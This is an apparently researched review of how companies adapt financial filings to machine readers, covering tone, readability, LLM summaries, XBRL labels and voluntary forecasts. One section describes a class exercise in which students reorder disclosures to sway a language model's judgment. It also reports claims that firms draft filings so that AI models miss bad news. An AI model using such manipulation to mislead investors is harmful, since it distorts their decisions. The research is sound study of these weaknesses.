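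The risk of lawsuits limits this change, which was 40% smaller in the quarter of industries where companies were most likely to face litigation. Investors who lose money can sue over statements that were too optimistic, so a lawyer may insist on keeping a word like "declined". The D&O Diary, a legal blog, suggests that insurers who cover directors and officers against such suits could run their own tone analysis to check whether a company is sacrificing accuracy to suit AI tools. That would further discourage such editing.

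The researchers' theoretical model adds a less obvious connection between formatting and tone. In it, the amount by which a company slants its tone is

*k*/(4*d*) × *V*/(*V* + *N*),

where *k* is what managers gain from a higher share price, *d* is the cost of slanting, *V* is investors' uncertainty about the company's value and *N* is the noise in the program's reading of the filing. Suppose *N* equals *V*, so that the last fraction is one half. If the company then formats its filing so well that *N* falls to zero, the fraction becomes 1, and slanting the tone twice as much becomes worthwhile. Programs trade more confidently on a clear signal, which gives each cheerful word more influence over the price.

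So the harmless change can encourage the troubling one. In the model, machine traders don't fully correct for the slant. That assumption is plausible soon after a scoring rule comes into use, but less so after several years.

### BERT and earnings calls

Because a single event can coincide with something else, the 2023 version by Cao and colleagues presents the release of BERT in 2018 as a second test alongside the word list. If companies adapt to whatever technology investors use, then after BERT's release, companies with more investors equipped with AI should have written fewer sentences that BERT would label negative.

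According to the June 2022 draft by Cao and colleagues, the share of negative sentences in management's discussion and analysis fell more at companies whose investors advertised AI jobs or were headquartered near plenty of technical talent. The researchers had to use these measures because their download data end before BERT's release.

This test uses much less data than the one for the word list, about 6,500 annual reports compared with about 158,500 filings. It covers 2016 to 2019 but leaves out 2018, so all the data from "after BERT" comes from 2019. When the researchers added the section that describes the business, the effect shrank, and for the measure based on job adverts it was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

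The researchers scored the filings with a version of FinBERT described in a 2020 paper, so companies writing in 2019 can't have tested their drafts on that exact model. They could have used BERT itself or something similar. If the effect is real, companies more probably had a general sense that programs now read whole sentences, and softened their wording beyond single words. The test also covers a period before language models were widely used to read filings.

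Managers may also adapt their voices. Cao and colleagues collected 43,462 recordings of earnings calls, in which executives present results and take questions, from 3,290 companies between 2010 and 2016. Software rated how positive and how excited the speakers sounded in each recording. When machine downloads of a company's filings were one standard deviation higher, the speakers sounded 0.28 standard deviations more positive. The link with excitement was much weaker. Both results barely changed after accounting for whether earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts, which makes it less likely that the managers simply had better news.

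Nobody logs which investors run voice software on a call, so the voice test uses downloads of written filings as a proxy for machine listeners. It also doesn't compare how companies spoke before and after machines began listening. Companies that attract quantitative funds may hire more polished speakers for other reasons, or pay for coaching they would want even if only people were listening.

### Later research on the word list

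If companies have learned to avoid the listed words, counting those words should now be less useful to investors. Cao and colleagues report that the newer list predicted share returns less well after 2011. They add that this often happens to published trading signals, because once many investors trade on a signal, prices adjust before the next investor can profit. The decline is therefore consistent with companies avoiding the listed words, but it would probably have happened anyway.

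Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, studied how the meanings of the words changed. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a set of numbers learned from the words around it. If "loss" appears increasingly often in mild or routine sentences, its numbers shift accordingly. They found that the list's negative words became less negative over time in annual reports.

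That would happen if companies cut "declined" where it described bad news and kept it in standard legal passages. It would also happen if those passages grew longer for some other reason, or if usage of the words drifted on its own. In each case, a fund that gives every listed word the same weight as in 2011 will overestimate how much bad news a filing contains.

Investors can also replace the list. García, Hu and Rohrer (2022) built new dictionaries in *The colour of finance words* by letting a program learn which words and word pairs went with rises and falls in share prices. Their dictionaries predicted price movements better than Loughran and McDonald's on data the program hadn't seen. Word pairs help because they show more context. A method fitted to prices could have beaten the older list even if no company had changed its wording, so the better predictions don't prove that companies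 had made the older list less accurate.

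## Hiding bad news from people and from language models

An investor who reads the sentence still learns that the pump maker's European sales fell, even if "came in below" replaces "declined". Obfuscation might hide the fall from that investor. Managers had a motive to obfuscate long before programs read filings, and much of the research on obfuscation concerns human readers.

### Making bad news costly to find

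*The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting* (Bloomfield, 2002) proposes that the more time and money investors need to extract a figure from public documents, the less completely share prices reflect it. Under the efficient markets hypothesis, by contrast, prices fully reflect all public information, so burying a fact deep in a filing would not change its effect on the share price. Bloomfield's hypothesis doesn't require investors to be irrational, because skipping a footnote is sensible when the time needed to read it is worth more than the information is likely to earn.

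A manager could therefore protect the share price by making bad news harder to find in the company's reports. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* opens with a 1998 remark by the investor Warren Buffett, who suspected that some companies feel legally obliged to mention certain subjects but don't want readers to understand them.

To look for this in thousands of filings, researchers need a measure of how hard a text is to read. Many use the Fog index, a formula from the early 1950s:

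Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

The result estimates how many years of formal education a reader needs to understand the text on first reading. Suppose the pump maker writes "European sales fell 12% after two customers bought cheaper pumps." The sentence has ten words, counting "12%" as one short word, and two of them, or 20%, have three or more syllables ("European" and "customers"). Its score is 0.4 × (10 + 20) = 12, roughly the level of someone finishing high school.

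The company could instead write "Revenue attributable to European operations decreased by 12%, reflecting modifications in the purchasing preferences of two of the company's customers." This sentence has 20 words, half of them long, so its score is 0.4 × (20 + 50) = 28. Text that scores above 18 is usually considered unreadable.

Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, found that companies with lower earnings file reports that are longer and score higher on the index. In Li's 2006 draft, which covers 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004, the average report scored 19.4, compared with 15.2 for a month of *Wall Street Journal* editorials. Loss-making companies scored 0.16 points higher than profitable ones after Li allowed for size, industry and other differences. Li calls this gap small, and about 125 more long words in an average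 report of 31,000 words would produce it. Loss-making companies' reports were also about 20% longer, a difference that is easier to see.

Li found a stronger link between how foggy a report was and whether profits lasted. Among profitable companies, moving from the clearest quarter of reports to the edge of the foggiest quarter meant that about five cents less of each dollar of profit carried over into the following year. The link was stronger where executives held many unexercised stock options, and so had more to gain from keeping the share price up for a while.

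Li found no link between a report's readability and share returns over the next four years. If hard-to-read reports had fooled investors, share prices should have fallen when the weak profits came in. Investors seem to have understood the reports well enough, and Li concludes that what managers gain from writing them this way "remains a puzzle".

### Complicated companies, complicated prose

A company's report may also be hard to read because the events it describes are hard to explain. If the pump maker closes a factory, sells a subsidiary and renegotiates its loans in one bad year, its report will be longer and denser than usual even if its managers are candid. Li acknowledges that bad news may simply be harder to present.

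Regulation can lengthen reports too. Bloomfield (2012), in *A Pragmatic Approach to More Efficient Corporate Disclosure*, blames much of the excess length on rules that push companies to disclose anything that might be relevant but don't discourage material that adds little. A lawyer following those rules would produce a bloated filing without wanting to hide anything.

*Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Bushee, Gow and Taylor, 2018) tries to separate the two explanations using earnings calls. Analysts ask questions to get information and have little reason to be obscure, so the complexity of their questions indicates how complex the subject is. The paper uses the analysts' Fog score to predict the managers' score, then treats the predicted part as information and the rest as obfuscation. If analysts' questions about the pump maker predict a score of 17 for its managers and the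 managers score 19, the extra two points count as obfuscation.

A larger information part was associated with less information asymmetry, the gap between what some investors know and what others do, while a larger obfuscation part was associated with more. According to Arnold's 2018 digest of the study for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, the sample was 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011. At the median, the obfuscation part was associated with up to 12% lower liquidity, meaning that investors found it harder to trade without moving the price. Arnold adds that the complex language of poorly performing companies usually contained both parts.

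The leftover part is better evidence of harmful complexity than a raw Fog score, but it includes all the complexity that the analysts' questions don't predict, so a manager who always talks in long sentences would score as an obfuscator. Analysts might also copy the managers' vocabulary, in which case some obfuscation would count as information.

Technical language can help when both sides understand it. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) studied earnings calls and found that precise language helped experts exchange information. Plain English reaches more people, but it may slow down a conversation between specialists.

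The Fog index is a poor way to settle any of this. Loughran and McDonald (2020), in *Textual Analysis in Finance*, point out that the most common "complex" words in annual reports include "financial", "company", "interest" and "agreement", which investors already know. The ten long words in the pump maker's foggy sentence likewise include "revenue", "company's" and "customers". The index also misses that sentence's worst fault, which is that it no longer mentions the cheaper pumps.

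Sentences are also hard to count in a document full of headings, lists and abbreviations, and the software Li used tends to understate the score for complicated documents. In earlier work, Loughran and McDonald found that the size of the computer file measured the readability of business documents better than the Fog index did. But file size can't show whether a filing is long because the company is complicated or because its managers are evasive.

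### What a machine summary removes

Some ways of hiding a fact depend on the reader getting tired, so a program can easily uncover it. Loughran and McDonald describe a study by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, who compared companies' filings with their earlier ones. An investor who bought shares in companies whose text had barely changed, and bet against those with larger changes, would have earned up to 1.88% a month after adjustment for risk. The changes were public, but most investors apparently didn't compare the documents. A program can do in seconds a comparison that would take a person hours, so this kind of hiding should become less effective as more funds automate the comparison.

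Long filings could likewise become less effective at hiding bad news if a language model summarises them. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev tested this in *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) with GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. They had it summarise about a fifth of all management discussions and earnings-call transcripts from 2009 to 2020, and set no limit on the length of the summaries. On average, the summaries were 25% as long as the discussions and 30% as long as the transcripts.

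The summaries also had a stronger tone than the originals, whether that tone was negative or positive on balance. The removal of boilerplate can explain this. Suppose a 10,000-word discussion contains 150 negative words, or 1.5 per hundred. If the model cuts it to 2,500 words by removing mostly routine passages and keeps 60 of the negative words, the rate rises to 2.4 per hundred. Kim and colleagues found that the summaries' tone explained the share price's reaction better than the originals' tone did.

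They measured tone with Loughran and McDonald's word list but did not test whether summarising restores the negative words that companies avoid. A model writes its summary in its own words, so it may well turn "came in below last year's" back into "declined". If so, a fund that summarised filings before counting words would undo some of the catering to machine readers as well as the padding.

Kim and colleagues define a document's "bloat" as the proportion of it that the model removes when summarizing. If a summary is a quarter as long as the original, bloat is 0.75. Of Disney's earnings calls, the one in November 2022 had the highest bloat. Critics accused the chief executive of playing down poor results, and the company dismissed him two weeks later. The model's summary left out his family's visit to Disneyland but kept the losses in the direct-to-consumer business.

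Across the sample, bloat was higher when a company made a loss and when its share price fell on the news, as one would expect if managers pad reports to hide bad results. Bloat was also associated with larger information gaps between investors, even after accounting for standard readability scores. Reports may also be longer after a bad year because there is more to explain, but this should affect bloat less than a simple page count because the model should keep explanations that matter. These findings are provisional because the January 2024 draft carries a notice that the researchers were re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions.

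### Filings that are hard for one reader and easy for another

A filing that is hard for people to read might be easy for machines if programs can handle its length. Du and Tang found that longer filings do tend to be more accessible to programs. They scored 400 annual reports from 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024 on two indexes. Their index of human burden combines the number of words with the length of sentences and words. Their index of machine accessibility combines the numbers of labelled facts, different accounting concepts and machine-readable tags.

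The researchers then split the reports at the median of each index. In each year, 35% to 40% of the reports were above both medians, so they were relatively hard for people to read but relatively accessible to programs. Because the splits are at the medians, the same share must be below both, which makes those reports easier for people but less accessible to programs. The remaining 20% to 30% were relatively hard for both people and programs or relatively easy for both.

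A company that wants to hide a fact from everyone has to make it hard to find for both people and machines. Long sentences make a report harder for people to read, but they don't remove the labels that machines use to read its tables. Removing those labels would hinder machines, but people could still read the tables on a screen. This applies to financial figures, which companies have to label, but most of a company's discussion of its risks has no such labels.

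The index of machine accessibility is also only a rough guide to what a language model can do with a filing. Du and Tang found a correlation of 0.18 between their structural measures and the models' accuracy, and the range of plausible values included zero.

### Changing the order without changing the words

Language models have their own weaknesses, some of which involve the order of a document's contents. In Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), Bradford Levy, who studies AI and financial markets at the University of Chicago, describes a class exercise in which students try to get a more favourable response from a language model by rearranging a company's disclosure. They can shuffle paragraphs or move a whole section to the front, but they may not rewrite anything. Some models pay less attention to what ends up in the middle. Other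 students try to reverse the effect, so that a company couldn't gain by rearranging its disclosure.

Reordering a report would not change its word count, and it might not affect an experienced analyst who goes straight to the accounts. The exercise therefore shows a weakness specific to language models. Real companies have less freedom than Levy's students because the 10-K prescribes the order of its main sections, but they can still choose the order of the risks within Item 1A and of the explanations within Item 7.

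Bloomberg Government also reports that some companies already draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down information that executives don't want to highlight. It names no company and gives no figures. The classroom exercise shows that rearranging text can affect some models, but it doesn't show that companies do this deliberately or that it has changed a share price.

### Finding a fact without using it

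A more detailed experiment suggests that a company may not need to rearrange its report to hide bad news from a language model. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) tested whether a fact that a model can find in a filing also affects its investment advice. A user who sees a model quote the right figure from a hundred-page report will probably assume that the model also took the figure into account in its advice.

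For each of twelve American companies, the researchers wrote a paragraph of bad news that fitted the rest of the filing. One might state, for example, that the company was close to breaking the terms of a loan. They also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length. They put each paragraph in the same place in a shortened filing and recorded how likely the model was to recommend selling the shares. The influence of the bad news is then

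influence = chance of "sell" with the bad news − average chance of "sell" with the neutral paragraphs.

If the model gives a 43% chance with the bad news and an average of 40% without it, the influence is three percentage points.

The researchers then lengthened the document from 2,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes) to 128,000, or roughly 95,000 words, by adding accounting and legal prose that had nothing to do with the company. Because the added text was irrelevant, a sensible reader would give the bad news the same weight at every length.

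Liu and Liu used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family for most of their tests. They also tested a stronger commercial Qwen model, asking it to estimate the chance that the company would default on its debts within a year.

| Length in tokens | Small model: rise in chance of "sell", in points | Commercial model: rise in stated chance of default, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
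| 32,000 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

Inserting any paragraph changes a model's answer slightly, so the researchers also inserted ten irrelevant ones per company to measure this noise. At 32,000 tokens, the bad news changed the small model's answer no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. The same was true of the commercial model only at 128,000 tokens, and the fall in its response to the bad news could be due to chance. When the researchers asked the small model directly about the bad news, it gave the right facts for all twelve companies at every length.

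Adding text also reduced the difference between the model's responses to mild and serious news. The researchers wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from nearly harmless to near default. In the short document, the worst version raised the small model's chance of "sell" 23 points above the mildest. At 128,000 tokens the difference was 4 points, although the model still ranked pairs of versions correctly 79% of the time, down from 93%. An investor using it would get advice that usually changed in the right direction but hardly differed between a minor problem and a near default. The commercial model kept 88% of the difference between its responses to the mildest and worst versions.

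Within the Qwen family, a larger model did much better. The disclosure moved its recommendation by 10.5 points in the short document and by 3.4 in the longest. Liu and Liu did not test the strongest models available in 2026, which might keep responding to a disclosure in even longer documents. But many investors will use cheaper models. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model, the disclosure's influence on the recommendation fell from 16.5 points to 2.9, and the model also became worse at finding the facts.

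### Real disclosures in complete filings

Liu and Liu wrote the paragraphs for their main experiment themselves. To check the result on real text, they took twenty complete 10-Ks and removed from each a passage the company had written, such as one about a legal settlement or the terms of a loan. When the larger Qwen model saw only about 2,000 tokens around the passage, the sixteen clearly adverse passages raised its chance of recommending a sale by an average of 4.2 points. In the complete filings, the passages had no measurable influence, although the model could state their contents in all twenty cases.

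This test is more realistic, but it has a weakness that the main experiment avoids. A complete 10-K contains much more about the company, and some of it may be a good reason to worry less about one loan, so a careful human analyst might also react less after reading the whole report. The result also rests on one model, because the small model did not respond to the real passages even in the short excerpts.

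As far as anyone knows, the companies wrote these passages for ordinary reasons, and the reader in the test was a model following the researchers' instructions. The test shows that a real disclosure can lose its influence on a model in a document of normal length. It doesn't show that any company made its report longer to hide bad news, or that a fund lost money because of this effect.

Still, the loss of influence gives companies a reason to write more, or at least removes a reason to be brief. Levy told Bloomberg Government that AI makes the push for shorter company documents increasingly irrelevant. That may be true for someone looking up a figure. In Du and Tang's experiment, surrounding the right passage with about 1,700 words from the same filing did not reduce the models' accuracy. But length mattered a great deal when Liu and Liu asked for a judgment instead of a fact. A 40,000-word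 filing is roughly 53,000 tokens, well past the point at which the small model stopped responding to the bad news.

The disclosure's position mattered less than Levy's exercise might suggest. In an 8,000-token document, moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the final question made almost no difference. Extending the document to 32,000 tokens while keeping the disclosure 1,000 tokens before the question reduced its influence by 0.8 points. These findings may be compatible with Levy's exercise, because his students move entire sections and try to change a model's overall impression, while Liu and Liu moved one paragraph over a limited range. Liu and Liu also cite earlier experiments in which models answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long text.

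Neither the classroom exercise nor Liu and Liu's experiments test whether a confident style, or text addressed to the model instead of to investors, can sway the model's judgment. Such effects would matter most where a model grades a document, as some programs now do with AI developers' safety reports.

### Why the fact gets lost

Liu and Liu also looked inside the small model to find out where the influence goes. When this model makes a decision, it can both look back at the earlier text and use a fixed-size summary that it updates as it reads.

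The researchers gave the model two copies of a filing that differed only in the disclosure, then swapped the model's running summaries of them. When the model read the copy with the bad news but carried the summary from the neutral copy, about two thirds of the disclosure's influence disappeared, even though the model could still look back at the words. When it read the neutral copy with the other summary, nearly half of the influence appeared. Preventing the model from looking back at the disclosure removed 44% to 48% of its influence. The disclosure therefore affects the model both through the summary and when the model looks back at it. The shares needn't add up to 100% because each route affects the other.

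A summary of fixed size has less room for each fact as the document grows, which would explain why length did more damage than distance. It would also explain why a direct question still works, since the question specifies what to look up. Liu and Liu say this explanation fits their results but is not yet proved. Other kinds of language model do not keep such a running summary.

### Getting the fact back into the decision

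The most effective remedy was to first ask the model about the specific risk in the filing, including the amounts. The researchers then put the model's answer next to the request for a recommendation, with the filing still available. At 128,000 tokens, this raised the influence of the bad news from 0.4 points to 8.5. In the twelve companies' complete 10-Ks, into which the researchers had inserted their own disclosures, the influence rose from about zero to 4.3.

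Other remedies did little. Repeating the original paragraph just before the decision made a difference of only 1.3 points, which is within the range of noise. Letting the commercial model reason for longer did not restore the influence in long documents and reduced it in short ones.

Summarising the filing section by section, a common way to handle long documents, was worse than doing nothing. The model took notes on each section and then based its decision on the notes alone. The bad news had no influence on the decision at any length because the notes seldom included it. Even at 2,000 tokens, it was missing from the notes in all 24 cases. The model filled the limited space with revenue, expenses and cash, and left out the single paragraph about a risk.

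That seems to conflict with the findings of Kim and colleagues, whose summaries kept the information that mattered to investors. But they did not limit the length of the summaries, and they measured overall tone, which can stay the same when any one paragraph is left out. A summary can correctly describe the pump maker's year as poor and still omit that its bank may soon demand repayment of a loan.

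Asking a specific question works only if the investor knows what to ask. In Liu and Liu's experiment, the question named the risk the researchers had planted. An investor can prepare questions about loans, lawsuits and large customers for every company, since those risks are common. But if the pump maker's problem is a faulty seal that could force a recall of ten years of pumps, a standard list of questions probably won't include it, and the company can disclose it accurately in one paragraph of a very long report.

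## When machine reading makes reports more accurate, and when it makes firms say less

A language model may give almost no weight to a paragraph about a faulty seal, but other programs are good at detecting inconsistencies in a company's numbers. Managers who know this have less to gain from falsifying the accounts. In *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Cao, Liang and Moon (2023) examined 44,528 annual observations of American companies from 2004 to 2016 and found that companies with more machine readers appeared less likely to misreport.

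### How a program catches a false number

Suppose the pump maker inflates its profit by counting pumps that don't exist as part of its year-end stock. Profit rises because the company seems to have used up less stock to make its sales. Analysts have long screened for such tricks with formulas that add up warning signs. One of these, the F-score, includes the terms

1.191 × change in inventory − 0.932 × change in return on assets,

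where inventory is the stock and return on assets is profit relative to everything the company owns. A higher score is more suspicious. If the manager adds one unit to the return on assets and 0.78 units to inventory, the two terms cancel and the score stays the same.

A program that also compares the two figures would detect the manipulation. If the honest changes were 1 for the return on assets and 4 for inventory, their ratio would be 0.25. After the manipulation, the changes are 2 and 4.78, and the ratio is 0.42. With 20 variables there are 190 such pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a manager who changes one figure can't keep all these relationships normal. A machine-learning model learns from data which relationships matter, so its scoring rule is also much harder to work out than a published formula.

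Cao, Liang and Moon estimated how suspicious a company would look to such a program by using an existing machine-learning model that predicts whether a company has misstated its accounts. The model uses more than a hundred variables, including financial figures, auditors' fees and credit ratings, and its average estimate of the risk of misstatement is 6%. They compared each company's estimated risk with the share of recent downloads of its 10-Ks that came from machines, which they identified in the same way as the research on tone did.

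When the machine share was one standard deviation higher, or 18 percentage points, restatement risk was 10% lower. For an average company, that means a fall from 6% to about 5.4%. The chance that the model would flag the company as high-risk was 31% lower. (A flag is far from proof: 21% of the flagged observations were actual misstatements.)

The 10% figure is more reliable because it comes from comparing each company with itself over time. Lasting differences between companies could explain part of the 31% figure, which comes from comparing companies within an industry. Both figures use a standard deviation calculated over thirteen years, during which the average machine share rose from 48% to 92%. By 2016, the standard deviation across companies was only 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a 3% to 4% reduction in risk.

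Machine readership was not significantly linked to the F-score or to two older measures of suspicious accounting. Cao, Liang and Moon expected this because investors could already detect such patterns without machine learning, so extra machine readers would add little. But they acknowledge that the older measures are noisy, so the tests may have missed a real effect.

### Did machine readers make the accounts more honest?

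Companies with clean accounts might attract machine readers because their filings are easier to process. To address this, Cao, Liang and Moon used the supply of information technology graduates near investors' headquarters, much as Cao, Jiang and colleagues did when studying formatting. If companies whose investors have more of these graduates nearby also misreport less, machine readership is a more plausible cause.

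They did misreport less by this test, but talent supply predicted machine readership very weakly. One standard deviation more talent raised the machine share by only about 0.2 percentage points. When the link is this weak, a small flaw in the assumptions can produce a large error in the estimate. Taken literally, the estimate also implies that a typical increase in machine readership would cut restatement risk by several times its average level, which is impossible. The talent test therefore adds little to the main result.

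The satellite test is more convincing. Data companies began selling satellite images of major retailers' car parks, and investors used programs to count the cars. If a retailer invented sales, the car counts could now expose it. After coverage began, restatement risk fell by 1.3 percentage points more at the covered retailers than at other companies. This difference is about a fifth of the average risk. The result suggests that managers respond when outsiders can check their figures against independent evidence. It is weaker evidence about how firms respond to machine readers of filings, because the images gave investors new facts as well as a new way to process them.

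Cao, Liang and Moon think managers mostly didn't move their manipulation to places where machines don't look, because actual restatements also fell, by 9% for each standard deviation increase in machine readership. The fall is notable because machine readers should also expose more errors, which would push restatements up. However, a restatement happens only after someone has found a problem, so restatements would also fall if managers had moved their manipulation somewhere nobody looks.

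There is also some doubt about what the risk model measures. Many of its best predictors, such as the bid-ask spread, auditors' fees and the number of investors betting against the shares, aren't figures that managers put in the accounts. Machine readership wasn't significantly linked to any single accounting predictor, and the researchers infer that combinations of non-accounting variables probably lowered the estimated risk. That doesn't fit well with the idea that managers stopped manipulating the accounts, although the fall in actual restatements doesn't depend on the model.

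The result was weaker when the researchers measured machine readership by the share of stock that investors with AI staff held. Restatement risk was 2.6% lower for each standard deviation of that measure, but the estimate was only marginally significant, and it was not significant when they compared each company with itself. The effect of machine downloads was stronger in industries with a high risk of lawsuits. Cao, Jiang and colleagues found that companies in such industries also softened their tone less, so the threat of being sued seems to encourage honesty in both cases.

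The study has circulated as a working paper, but Cao's January 2026 CV does not list it as a publication or a current working paper (Cao 2026).

### Labelled numbers and fuller footnotes

The SEC's XBRL rule allows a cleaner test, since the regulator decided when each company had to start. The largest companies began labelling the figures in their main financial statements in June 2009, and a year later they also had to label every figure in the footnotes. Smaller companies followed in two later groups. The rule required companies to label their figures but not to disclose any new ones.

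Footnotes give the detail behind the totals. The pump maker's balance sheet might show $200 million of debt, while a footnote lists each loan with its interest rate and due date. Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, compared companies that had to label their footnotes with similar companies that didn't yet have to. The companies that had to label them began to include more figures.

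Companies benefit from publishing details only if somebody uses them, and omitting details does them little harm if nobody notices. Labels make details easier to use and omissions easier to notice, because a program can line up the same figure for every company in an industry. If five competitors publish the due dates of their loans and the pump maker doesn't, its cell in the resulting table is empty. This makes the unravelling argument more realistic.

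An earlier draft, Blankespoor's *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (2012), supports this account. A program counted the figures in the footnotes of 13,969 annual reports, including 323 from the first group of companies to label those figures in detail. The increase was larger at companies that are hard to understand from summary figures, such as those with volatile earnings or operations in several industries. It was smaller where many analysts followed the company or institutions held much of its stock, as expected if those readers were already checking the footnotes. The 2019 version also finds signs that both regulators and other readers contributed to the pressure.

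Companies might instead have published less, either to avoid scrutiny or to save the cost of labelling. Blankespoor thought this unlikely because most of that cost comes from setting up the system, so each extra label adds little.

The count doesn't show whether the additional figures were useful. Blankespoor's draft warns that more numbers can mean more noise for investors to sift through. *Can XBRL detailed tagging of footnotes improve financial analysts' information environment?* offers some evidence of a benefit. After the rule took effect, analysts' forecasts of the next quarter's earnings became more accurate and closer to one another, though the recovery from the financial crisis might also have made earnings easier to predict. The SEC (2026) credits closer monitoring of machine-readable data with more quantitative disclosure and more consistent reporting of earnings.

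### A reader that doesn't recognise silence

Many companies also publish management forecasts, their own predictions of figures such as sales or earnings. These forecasts are voluntary, so a company can stop giving them. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* that language models can give companies a reason to stop. The paper was on the programme of the American Finance Association's *Corporate Disclosure* session (2026) in January.

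In the model, a company has some news and must either disclose it truthfully or stay silent. Some investors rely on human readers and others on an AI reader. The AI reader always finds a disclosure if there is one. If there isn't, it invents a figure, drawn at random from the range of plausible values. Investors know this happens but can't tell an invented figure from a real one.

In a simple version of the model, human readers never miss a disclosure, and each company's news falls on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. If all the readers are human, silence looks bad and every company discloses, just as the pump makers published their return rates. If all the readers are AI, every company with news below 50 stays silent. If half are human and half are AI, companies with news below about 29 stay silent.

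A company exactly at that cutoff does equally well either way:

| Company's choice | Value after a human reads | Average value after an AI reads | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose news of 29.3 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| Stay silent | 14.6 | 39.6 | 27.1 |

When a company stays silent, a human reader infers that its news is between 0 and 29.3, so the investor assumes the average, 14.6. An AI reader instead invents a figure. If that figure is above 29.3, the investor thinks the company may have disclosed it, and so values the silent company at 39.6 on average. The same doubt hurts companies that do disclose, because an investor using AI values a real 29.3 at only 25.0 in case it was invented.

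Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues tested whether a real model makes such errors by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for the 2020 earnings forecasts of 100 companies, 100 times each. Half of the companies had issued a forecast. The model invented a forecast 61.5% of the time for companies that had not issued one. It failed to supply one 23.3% of the time for companies that had, although the theory assumes that an AI reader never misses a disclosure. The researchers gave the model no filings, so it had to answer from memory. Du and Tang's experiment suggests that a language model given the right document would do much better.

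### Fewer forecasts after ChatGPT

The researchers then used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to test the theory on 1,252 companies. They couldn't observe which analysts used ChatGPT, so they checked the analysts' résumés. They classed analysts with technical skills or a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as likely users. Of the 1,252 companies, 525 had at least one likely user among the analysts following them.

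After the release, those companies became less likely than the others to issue a forecast in a given quarter. The difference was 19.8% of the average probability across the sample, so if half of all companies issued a forecast in an average quarter, it would be about ten percentage points. For forecasts of earnings per share, the difference was 37.0%. The two groups had not differed significantly in the seven quarters before the release, and the gap began to open one quarter after it.

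Other results also fit the theory. Analysts reacted less to the forecasts companies still issued, though only when the news was good. The drop was larger at companies with foreign operations, where an AI reader might more easily mistake unrelated information for a disclosure. But this difference was much less clear when the researchers measured complexity by the number of geographic regions in a company's accounts.

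Investors also seemed to process information faster. Among companies that issued forecasts, the share prices of those with technical analysts absorbed earnings news more quickly after ChatGPT's release. Across all companies, however, the researchers found no significant change in how much information prices contained. They suggest that faster reading and fewer forecasts may have cancelled each other out, but warn that about a year of data may be too little to show the full effect.

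The weakest part of this test is its measure of AI use. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of workers with technical degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40% of those with degrees in business, economics or communication. This six-point gap seems small for such a large drop in forecasts. In addition, GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it couldn't draw on information about a 2023 forecast unless someone supplied it.

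Technical analysts probably also follow more technology companies, whose future sales became harder to predict once ChatGPT appeared. Managers at those companies might have stopped forecasting for that reason alone. The absence of an earlier difference doesn't count against this explanation, because the uncertainty would have started at the same time. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out such explanations without assigning AI use at random.

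The theory's prediction also depends on how badly the AI reader handles silence. In one extension, the reader sometimes correctly reports that a company disclosed nothing. If it does this often enough, silence hurts a company more than it would with distracted human readers, so companies disclose more. Companies also disclose more if the figures the AI invents are so low or so predictable that investors can spot them. *Disclosure under noisy information processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu) finds that even a noisy reader can lead every company to disclose when disclosure costs little. A company that stopped forecasting because of ChatGPT in 2023 might therefore have reason to start again as models improve.

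### Tone, checkable numbers and voluntary statements

Companies seem to respond differently depending on whether a reader can check a statement and would notice if it were missing.

| Part of the report | Can a reader check it? | Change linked to machine reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | No, because no choice of words is the correct one | Fewer words that programs count as negative |
| Figures in the accounts | Yes, against other figures and outside data | Less apparent misreporting |
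| Figures in the footnotes | Yes, and labels make gaps easier to see | More figures |
| Sales and earnings forecasts | Only once the results arrive | Fewer forecasts after ChatGPT |

This matches the model's predictions for tone and for checkable figures, which are based on how easy and safe each edit is. A firm can drop a forecast as easily as it can change a verb, and dropping it is even safer if the reader fills the gap with a plausible figure.

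Machine reading doesn't always lead companies to cut what is voluntary. Companies had considerable freedom over how much detail to put in their footnotes, and they added more. XBRL made missing figures easier to notice, but when a language model invents forecasts, it is harder to tell that a company left one out. How easily readers can spot an omission may matter more than whether a rule requires the statement.

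The strength of the evidence varies by row. Blankespoor's result is the strongest of the three new ones because the SEC set the timing, although it concerns labels that help programs rather than a particular kind of program. The misreporting evidence is a plausible correlation with some support from satellite data. The forecast evidence comes from one early period and depends on a rough guess about which analysts used ChatGPT. The studies also cover different years and kinds of machine reader, so changes in technology could partly explain the contrast between the rows.

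None of these studies tracked tone, accounts and forecasts together in the same companies. Cao, Liang and Moon checked whether manipulation had moved elsewhere in the accounts, but not whether it had moved into the wording. Cao, Jiang and colleagues found softer wording at companies whose reports were heavily downloaded, in roughly the same years. The pump maker might therefore stop overstating its stock because a program would detect it, and put more effort into describing a bad year in words that the program doesn't count.

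## Greenwashing and other claims that outrun the facts

The pump maker has to report its sales, and an auditor checks the figure. It has more freedom when it writes about its effect on the environment, because auditing of sustainability reports is much less developed. Greenwashing means making environmental performance look better than it is, through the claims a company makes, the facts it selects or the words it uses. Researchers have built many programs to detect greenwashing, but almost nobody has tested whether companies write differently because of them.

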